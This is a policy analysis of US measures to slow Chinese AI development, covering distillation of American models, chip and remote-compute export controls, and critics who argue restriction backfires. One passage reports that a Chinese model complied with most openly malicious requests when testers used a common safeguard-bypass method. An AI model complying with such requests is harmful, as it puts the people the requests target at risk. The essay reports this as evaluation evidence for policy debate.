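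US officials believe that cutting off distillation would matter a great deal. In a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, is more careful in its October paper, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that test scores alone cannot separate these from the effects of copying. The length of any delay from cutting off distillation depends on how much Chinese models owe to American ones, and the value of that delay depends on how far behind Chinese developers already are.

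### Gains and costs

Supporters favor these restrictions partly for military reasons. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the Select Committee that selling China cutting-edge AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).

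A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Papers and patents do not show what the armed forces use. SCSP found documented state use or research involving the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

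Restricting Chinese access could also limit political repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic fears that AI could remove that need. It also expects a close race to make laboratories in both countries release models sooner and test them less. Chinese models often have weaker safeguards. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That result is for one model from 2025, although Anthropic cites a similar finding about a Moonshot model from 2026.

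Some supporters want American companies to have a lead so that they can slow down without falling behind. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* as a source of Chinese progress that may be both important and relatively easy to reduce.

Anthropic sees little sign that chip controls are speeding up China's own chip industry, which is the usual worry about them, and notes that Beijing's big programmes to build such an industry began years before the controls. The Select Committee argues that selling chips to China also harms the US while supplies are short, because each Nvidia H200 that goes to China uses memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American data centre. This argument would no longer hold if the shortage ended.

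Waiting could also be expensive if Chinese models later have to be removed from American systems. In November the chairmen of two House committees compared Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and the country later spent billions of dollars removing it. The chairmen's report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy.

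Supporters say less about the downsides of restricting know-how, such as losing foreign researchers or publishing less. The fourth premise fails if restrictions make China self-sufficient sooner, or if trying to stay ahead makes the race more dangerous.

### What supporters want done

The Select Committee made the most detailed proposals, most of them bills already before Congress.

| How Chinese developers get what they need | What the committee proposes |
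|---|---|
| Buying chipmaking equipment | MATCH Act: stop sales of key tools to any buyer in China, and stop companies servicing controlled tools in advanced Chinese factories |
| Buying chips legally | AI OVERWATCH Act: require a licence for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern. SCALE Act: set limits according to what China can make itself |
| Smuggling chips | Chip Security Act: require features that help detect diverted chips. STOP Shells Act: extend controls to subsidiaries that blacklisted companies mostly own |
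| Renting chips abroad | Remote Access Security Act: let BIS control cloud access as it controls exports |
| Distilling American models | Treat deceptive or unauthorised distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, and consider blacklisting DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax |

The blacklist is BIS's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export to a company on it, and the committee wants BIS to deny licences by default for these three. BIS added Z.ai to the list in January 2025. The committee also wants heavier penalties and a centre where AI companies and the government can share information about threats. The November rule on remote access met part of the committee's demand on rented chips without a new law.

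SCSP accepts distillation as a standard technique but objects to unauthorised distillation, in which developers use deception or get round access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities. It describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests to American models and hide where they came from. One argument for stopping such distillation early is that once a company has trained its own model on the answers, it keeps what it has gained even if the American developer later closes the account. If the company publishes the weights, others can build on them too, including Chinese state bodies.

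### What companies already do

Some developers restrict Chinese customers voluntarily. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to improve their own through distillation.

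OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies the Pentagon has accused of links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" and that it sells where it can watch for misuse (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026).

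In June OpenAI cut off some of these customers, who were linked to Alibaba, on suspicion of distillation and informed the US government, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic admitted that its own, stricter ban was hard to enforce, and it had just begun to block workarounds. The Select Committee found Chinese sellers openly offering access to American models on the shopping site Taobao, where Claude was apparently the most sought after. A ban by one company also does little if a Chinese developer can buy a similar model from another, which is one reason some supporters prefer a rule that binds all the companies.

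### Who gains from protection

The companies asking for protection would profit from it, because Chinese models compete with theirs on price. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. Jones (2026), of the research group Failure-First, accepts that Chinese frontier AI carries real risks but rejects Anthropic's remedy, arguing that concentrating the technology in a few American laboratories does not amount to democratic governance. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes the White House's memo on distillation as an attempt to keep access to AI in line with American interests.

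Supporters can answer that a company's motive does not make its argument false, and that congressional committees and security agencies have reached similar conclusions. Anthropic has also given up sales. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive told the Financial Times the ownership ban would affect the company's revenue. OpenAI and Google have the same interest in weakening Chinese rivals and still chose to sell to some of them, so commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic acted differently.

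This reply is only partly convincing. The ban keeps Anthropic's models away from companies that might copy them, so it has commercial benefits as well as costs. The outside support is also less independent than it looks. SCSP's main figures on distillation come from Anthropic's allegations, which SCSP says nobody has independently verified. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chairs SCSP.

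The objection about self-interest is stronger against some proposals than others. Aschenbrenner's security measures would cost the laboratories money and slow their staff down, so self-interest hardly explains them. But none of the three requests in Anthropic's *2028* would require American laboratories to protect their own secrets better. New rights over model outputs would clearly favour the companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that copyright in outputs would let AI companies control what other people do with text the companies did not write. The Select Committee's definition of distillation raises a similar problem, because training a competing model in breach of a developer's terms of service would meet it. The companies write those terms, so they could help decide what the government treats as a controlled transfer of technology.

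## The case for controlling chips rather than ideas

Some people who want to slow Chinese AI would put nearly all the government's effort into controlling chips. They expect methods to leak regardless, but a leak cannot supply a company with the 10,000 chips it needs. Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at RAND in 2025, has made this case most fully. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, published in January 2025, Heim and Huang accepted that AI abilities "will inevitably diffuse", because better methods make each one cheaper to reproduce. They saw chip controls as a way to gain time, and wanted democracies to use it to build defences against misuse as well as to stay ahead.

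Chips suit export controls because, unlike training methods, they can't be copied and shared. Many companies can use the same method, but each needs its own chips. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and those factories depend on machines that weigh about 165 tons and cost over $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Officials can also roughly count chips and ask sellers where they went.

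A chip can also do only one job at a time. If a developer uses its chips for a month on a failed experiment, it can't get that time back, whereas any number of people can use a method at once. Chips become outdated too. Heim and Huang thought the real test for Chinese companies would come when they had to upgrade or extend the data centres they had built before the controls.

### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

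In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year despite the controls. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and has little room to try anything new. By the same reasoning, a country short of chips should have fewer companies at the frontier, train fewer models at once and serve fewer customers.

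The chip shortage matters before the final training run. Ashley Lin and Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), compare a developer to a chemist who tries many mixtures before finding the right one. A developer's failed experiments also use compute. A developer with a tenth of the chips must try fewer ideas, test them at a smaller scale or wait longer for results. Limiting chips therefore also limits know-how, at least the kind that a developer has to discover for itself.

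Final training runs could become a bigger obstacle for Chinese companies if they keep growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a leading model could need millions by 2030. Heim estimated that a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The Huawei chips would use more electricity, and engineers would find it harder to make so many work together.

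After training, the developer needs chips to run the model for its customers. Heim and Huang wrote that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute for this, though OpenAI used about half in 2025. A company that cannot meet demand loses revenue that would have paid for more chips. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API after R1's success in early 2025. According to AI Frontiers, this was presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone.

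Developers also use the same chips to produce training data. A developer can have its model attempt thousands of problems, keep the attempts that pass a test and train the next model on them. Reasoning models write long answers, so this work depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. The H20, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China, had about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed, but its memory was fast, so Lin and Heim wanted to stop those sales.

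Better methods reduce the need for chips, but they do so for everyone. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", which lets a small developer reach an existing level of ability with fewer chips, from a "performance effect", which lets a large developer go further with the chips it has. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, could train the same model on 1,000. A company with 200,000 chips could train a model that would previously have taken 400,000, and it would still have 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used. This assumes that the larger company learns the method too, which it could in DeepSeek's case because DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail.

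### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia altered its chips slightly to stay within the limits, and one of the altered chips, the H800, worked about as well for DeepSeek as an H100. Lin and Heim say that the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. A similar delay weakened the limits on high-bandwidth memory. News of the plan came out in July 2024 but the restrictions did not follow until December, which gave Chinese companies five months to stockpile.

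In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

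President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he announced that his administration would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes him but argues that policymakers must also weigh other American interests, such as market share, when setting controls.

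The rule implementing the decision, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence for such chips. BIS now considers applications case by case, and exporters must meet several conditions. The exports must not cause delays for American customers, and China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

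The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than for one in its own data centre in Malaysia. If it rented an H200 from a Malaysian company, it needed no licence.

Few H200s seem likely to reach China soon. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that Nvidia has licences for limited quantities but expects no meaningful shipments in the near term, because both governments restrict them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, had expected the sales to ease Chinese developers' shortage for a while. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes that the US focus on keeping its total compute ahead of China's rather than on keeping China a chip generation behind. This fits Heim's argument better, since enough older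 chips can match the capacity of a smaller number of new ones.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS did not consider it an export. The agency advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

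The rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Its licence requirement covers chips for data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the other main terms:

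- A data centre that begins to supply such companies after it has received its chips needs a licence too. One that was already supplying them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
- Exporters need a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies' sites there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
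- The data-centre rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see.

BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control on model weights.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip.

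That is tiny by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used roughly 1,600 times as much compute, and OpenAI 2,300 times as much. But 760 H100s could still train a serious model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in about 14 weeks, on the assumptions used earlier for that model. A developer with only 760 would struggle to run the many experiments that come before such a training run, or to serve millions of users afterwards.

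Renting just under the limit in several places would not help a developer split up one large training run, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them work as a single whole. A developer could still use unlinked sites to run small experiments or generate training data. Morrison Foerster expects companies that comment on the rule to treat the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites as major issues. The exemption for recommender systems creates another difficulty, because someone has to check that the customer is not using the same chips to train a language model.

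### Does the shortage slow Chinese developers?

In the clearest recent case, Moonshot AI forecast that losing all its overseas compute would at least double the six months between its major releases, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. If release dates depended only on compute, this would suggest about half the compute Moonshot uses to develop models is abroad. Other factors also affect release dates, so this is only a rough estimate.

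Moonshot's behaviour fits the forecast. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess 2026) described the company's search for rented chips in Europe. The week BIS released its rule, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October rental price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell chip, $150 million would pay for about 2,200 chips for a year. Even if each counted as only one H100, that is almost three times the threshold.

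The rental market seems to have reacted as well. The Business Times reported that the B300's hourly price had fallen 7 per cent, to $7.19, by late November, and that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price could have fallen for other reasons. If those centres find American customers, the rule will have moved compute from Chinese companies to China's competitors.

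Access to chips overseas may also help explain Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that surprised many people in July. *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly to train its models. He gave no public evidence. If he is right, K3 may show what a Chinese company can do with the chips that the controls were supposed to deny it. That would weaken the argument, available to critics of the controls, that K3 proves a Chinese company can reach the frontier despite them.

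The effect on China's chip industry is better established. According to the 2025 study in AI Frontiers, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC, if there had been no restrictions on chipmaking equipment. It would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and would probably have bought many more. With the restrictions in place, Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, the US Commerce Secretary told Congress. China had legally imported about five times as many downgraded Nvidia chips the year before.

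Nobody can observe this alternative history, and the estimate for SMIC depends on whether the Chinese government would have supported the company and whether its engineers would have learned to use the machines well. The first sale is a fairly firm starting point, however, because the Dutch government blocked an existing order.

However, the same study finds that the controls had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models by July 2025. It also mentions media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be sitting unused. Those reports cast doubt on a severe shortage, although China's best developers could still have been short of chips while others sat idle in the many data centres that state-owned companies had built and run badly.

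Heim's predictions have also had mixed results. As he expected, China has exported very little AI computing capacity. By mid-2025 the only known deal for Huawei chips abroad was for 3,000 in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement. But he also expected the shortage of computing capacity to limit how many companies could stay at the frontier, and several Chinese companies were still training very large models in late 2026. So far the controls have limited how many chips China can make and how much computing it can sell abroad. Their effect on its best models was harder to find until the US government also targeted rented compute.

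### Smuggling and weak enforcement

Smugglers have brought many chips into China, but the largest known leak came through an ordinary factory order. TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for a Chinese front company that passed them to Huawei. Heim estimated that they could provide as much compute as about 1 million H100s, far more than the highest estimates of smuggling at the time. Epoch AI thinks all Chinese companies together owned about that much compute at the end of 2025, so either Huawei had not yet built many of the dies into chips or one of the estimates is wrong.

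Supporters reply that smuggling on this scale is hard to sustain. The AI Frontiers study cites the logistical problems of moving millions of chips in secret, and a company that depends on smugglers cannot easily plan a large data centre. The government can also catch such schemes if it looks for them. Lin and Heim called BIS "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and wanted it to hire people who understand chips.

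Enforcement can be slow, as it has been with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police the following month. The Justice Department's criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

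A government can restrict chips more easily than ideas, but it can also trade away those restrictions more easily, which is awkward for supporters of chip controls. Trump allowed H200 sales three years after the first ban, and CSIS's *Export Controls* lists trade bargaining and raising revenue among the ways governments have used the controls. A government can grant a chip licence one year and refuse it the next, but it can't take back a secret training method once it has shared it. This makes chip licences tempting to offer in trade talks, and Chinese companies can stock up while sales are allowed.

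### Huawei's growth

Supporters of chip controls argue that Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's. Feith said in Senate testimony in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still slower than the H100 that Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of rated computing power, and critics expect it to make American chips unnecessary. Supporters answer that Huawei leads in China partly because Nvidia can sell so little there.

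China could match an American data centre by using more of its weaker chips, but its factories would struggle to make enough of them. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* puts the cost of SMIC's most advanced process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's equivalent. The share of SMIC's chips that come out usable is reportedly only about a third of TSMC's.

These comparisons support the claim that Huawei will not catch up within a year or two, but they are weaker evidence about the longer term. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the restrictions have led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips, and withholding American chips has no effect on a country that no longer buys them.

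### Scarcity and efficient methods

DeepSeek's success convinced many people that US chip controls were backfiring. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to get more out of limited computing power, so rules meant to slow China's progress might be speeding it up.

Lin and Heim doubt that a shortage of chips helps on balance. American companies also work hard to save compute, since they can use every chip they free for something else. Lin and Heim argue that if a shortage produced better ideas, small start-ups would lead the field. DeepSeek had built Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls, and may have needed all that capacity to find its efficient methods by trial and error. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end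 chips".

Liang also said that Chinese developers needed about twice the compute to get the same results, and that their less efficient use of training data doubled that again, to about four times. Heim and Huang treat this gap as evidence that compute holds DeepSeek back. It is also a gap in know-how, since better methods would have reduced it without more chips. That makes chips and ideas harder to separate than the chips-first argument suggests. If Chinese methods catch up, developers there will get up to four times as much out of the same number of chips.

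Heim and Huang also replied that the controls needed time, because effective limits on chips had begun only in October 2023. That argument was reasonable in January 2025. It is less persuasive three years after the limits began, although supporters can fairly say that Chinese developers spent most of those years renting the restricted chips abroad.

### Distillation as a way round the chip limits

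A Chinese developer that cannot generate enough training data on its own chips can buy answers from an American model and train on them, a practice called distillation. Chip limits make this more attractive, so a policy that controls only chips may encourage it. The developer is in effect using the American company's data centre for part of its work, and the export rules on chips do not cover that use.

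The usual reply is that distillation also takes compute. Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek needed a great deal of compute for R1, including for distillation and generating its own data. Chip limits therefore make distillation more tempting but also less useful, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

By late November 2026, Chinese developers were losing access to both chips and ideas. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American companies blocking distillation in the same weeks that BIS restricted rented compute. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because of the distillation blocks, so it will be hard to attribute any further delays to chip controls alone.

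## The case that restriction defeats itself

Some critics accept that American restrictions slow Chinese developers. But they argue that the restrictions also push China to build its own chips, draw users to free Chinese models, and make researchers and allied governments less willing to depend on the United States. If they are right, a rule could set Chinese laboratories back by a year and still leave the United States weaker ten years later.

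Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a moderate version of this case to the House Select Committee on China in April. He would keep the limits on cutting-edge chips, extreme ultraviolet machines and anything that helps the Chinese military. But he warned that controls may speed up the development of China's chip industry in the medium and long term. He wanted most of the government's effort to go into American energy supply, open models and computing power for universities. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

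Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls had failed and had given Chinese competitors the motivation and state support to move faster. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this view, since it would sell the chips they block.

### Chinese companies build what they cannot buy

Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chipmakers had about 41 per cent, roughly half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Chan cites. Huawei was forecast to produce 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

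The rise in Chinese companies' market share is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ban on Nvidia can raise their share even if they sell no more chips. Suppose Nvidia sold 90 chips in China for every 10 that Chinese companies sold. If a ban cut Nvidia's sales to 14 and Chinese companies still sold 10, their share would rise to about 42 per cent. The production forecasts may not come true, but they are better evidence, because a senior US Commerce Department official had estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

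Chan thinks the controls led the Chinese government to make chips a higher priority and Chinese AI laboratories to start working with Huawei and Cambricon to make their models run well on Chinese hardware. Huawei has also made its newest chip more compatible with CUDA, the software platform that programmers use for Nvidia's chips, so switching takes less work. A laboratory that has already switched has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if Washington lifts the ban.

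By early 2025 Washington had largely stopped disputing that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of the assumptions behind US policy, called it "an implicitly accepted cost". Washington hoped that China would struggle if it had to build everything alone. However, the Dutch and Japanese governments refused to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if servicing stopped, Chinese engineers who knew the machines would take over the work, and foreign suppliers would no longer see what the factories could do. SMIC reportedly raised the share of usable chips on Huawei's AI production line from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. Supporters of controls can fairly read this as a sign that the restrictions were too loose.

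Defenders of the controls mainly reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls existed. Chan's own history supports them: China's two largest chip manufacturers date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls did not create that ambition, but they probably did create demand for Chinese chips, because a Chinese AI company that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to settle for Huawei's.

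The substitution argument is stronger against limits on chips than against limits on chipmaking equipment, because a ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Chan accepts that equipment controls are why Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but he expects commercial use to be years away.

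The two sides also disagree about which years matter. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and if that is right, slowing Chinese laboratories now could be worthwhile even if it strengthens China's chip industry in the 2030s. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government services. Slightly weaker models running on Chinese chips may be good enough for much of that.

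Chinese developers have also found substitutes for American know-how. DeepSeek designed a sparse attention method, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and Z.ai has since adopted it. Even if American companies withhold their own methods, Chinese laboratories can still use the ones they publish for each other.

### Chinese developers win users with free models

A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to publish its model's weights. When DeepSeek could not serve everyone who wanted R1 in early 2025, American cloud companies and apps such as Perplexity ran the model on their own chips. This eased the load on DeepSeek's service, according to Rhodium Group, and the model kept spreading. Open publication also lets Chinese laboratories learn from one another's experiments, which matters more to them because each can run fewer.

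The strategy has won users. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and that developers now base more new models on Chinese originals. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never use it.

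The November 2026 report by two House committee chairmen describes the use of Chinese AI at American companies. The committees examined Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The uses include customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs the assistant on US infrastructure. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

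Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the House Homeland Security Committee found much of the use hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. But the chairmen do not dispute companies' reasons for using Chinese open-weight models. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they recognised that these models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation.

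The chairmen see all this as a Chinese strategy rather than an American mistake. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers lose a lot of money and rely partly on state funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so models that were free may not stay free.

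Beijing gains limited influence when Airbnb uses Qwen if the model runs on American servers, because the developer cannot read customers' data or switch the model off. Some risks remain, including censorship and hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss, and Airbnb still depends on the Chinese developer for better versions. The commercial loss is more certain, because an American company that might have sold Airbnb a model has not.

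Supporters of restriction can also reply that American companies made this opening themselves. Chan says they have less incentive to release strong open models, and they earn far more from closed ones. Selling more chips to China would not change that. Chinese developers with plenty of chips might have kept more models closed and charged for access, but there is no way to test this. Both sides favour American open models as a remedy. Chan suggests financial incentives, and the chairmen want a national open-weight initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

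### Fewer AI researchers move to the United States

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. The country still has the most AI authors and inventors, with about 220,500 in the same data set, more than four times as many as India, which comes second.

Restrictions on know-how could be part of the reason. The deemed-export rule can apply to foreign employees, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's two most advanced models at first covered the company's foreign staff, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. A foreign researcher with offers in San Francisco and Zurich might reasonably hesitate to take the San Francisco job if a government letter could interrupt it.

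But export controls are only one possible cause, and the figures cannot separate their effect from that of immigration policy or changes in where the jobs are. The 80 per cent fall came well after the chip controls of October 2022, which suggests something more recent mattered too.

The measure has other limits. The detailed data give net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 on a 12-month rolling average, but more departures could produce the same fall as fewer arrivals. The data also identify only talent outside China, so they probably miss people who move straight from Chinese universities, the group that suspicion of China would be most likely to deter. No other country in the data gained more than a small fraction of what the United States lost, and Canada and Germany had more departures than arrivals in 2025, so many researchers may have stayed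 where they were.

Chip controls put little direct burden on researchers, so the talent argument counts mainly against restricting know-how and access to models. Supporters of those restrictions can answer that a laboratory needs to vet only the people who see its most valuable secrets. The laboratory would lose less talent that way than by excluding whole nationalities, but this assumes it can tell in advance which secrets are the most valuable.

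### Allies look for other suppliers

Allies worry when American controls show that Washington can cut off anyone's access. The June 2026 order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two strongest models worldwide, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived its GLONASS system, China built BeiDou, and even Europe, an American ally for decades, built Galileo. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

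An ally would find it harder to build its own frontier AI than its own navigation system. A navigation system can serve for many years, whereas the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Rhodium judged that even France's ambitious 2025 investment plan would probably rely on American chips and cloud companies.

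Some critics therefore expect these customers to turn to China. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says this is likely, and CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. CEPA also says China now has the larger share of the global AI market. This could be true of usage, but not of revenue, where Chinese companies are far behind.

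So far, there is more evidence of distrust than of customers leaving. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced systems. These attempts suggest that some governments wanted better terms from Washington.

Rationing can cause resentment even when nobody loses access. The United States never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but allies saw how Washington ranked them. The rule placed Poland, Austria and the Baltic states in a less favoured group than many of their EU neighbours. Rhodium expected such rationing to cause diplomatic trouble, and possibly competition cases against the American companies that benefited.

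Supporters of restriction can answer much of this by treating China differently from other countries. Clear criteria and guaranteed access for allies would remove much of the uncertainty without helping Chinese developers. Supporters can also point out that Chinese suppliers are no safer than American ones, because Beijing can restrict access too.

### Beijing's case and its own controls

Beijing says publicly that distillation is a standard technique and that the United States uses controls to contain China, and it warns of possible countermeasures. American experts agree that distillation is common. They object only when developers use deception to do it, and Beijing's defence does not address that objection. The charge of containment is harder to dismiss, because in the future that Anthropic prefers for 2028, Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a few autocracies.

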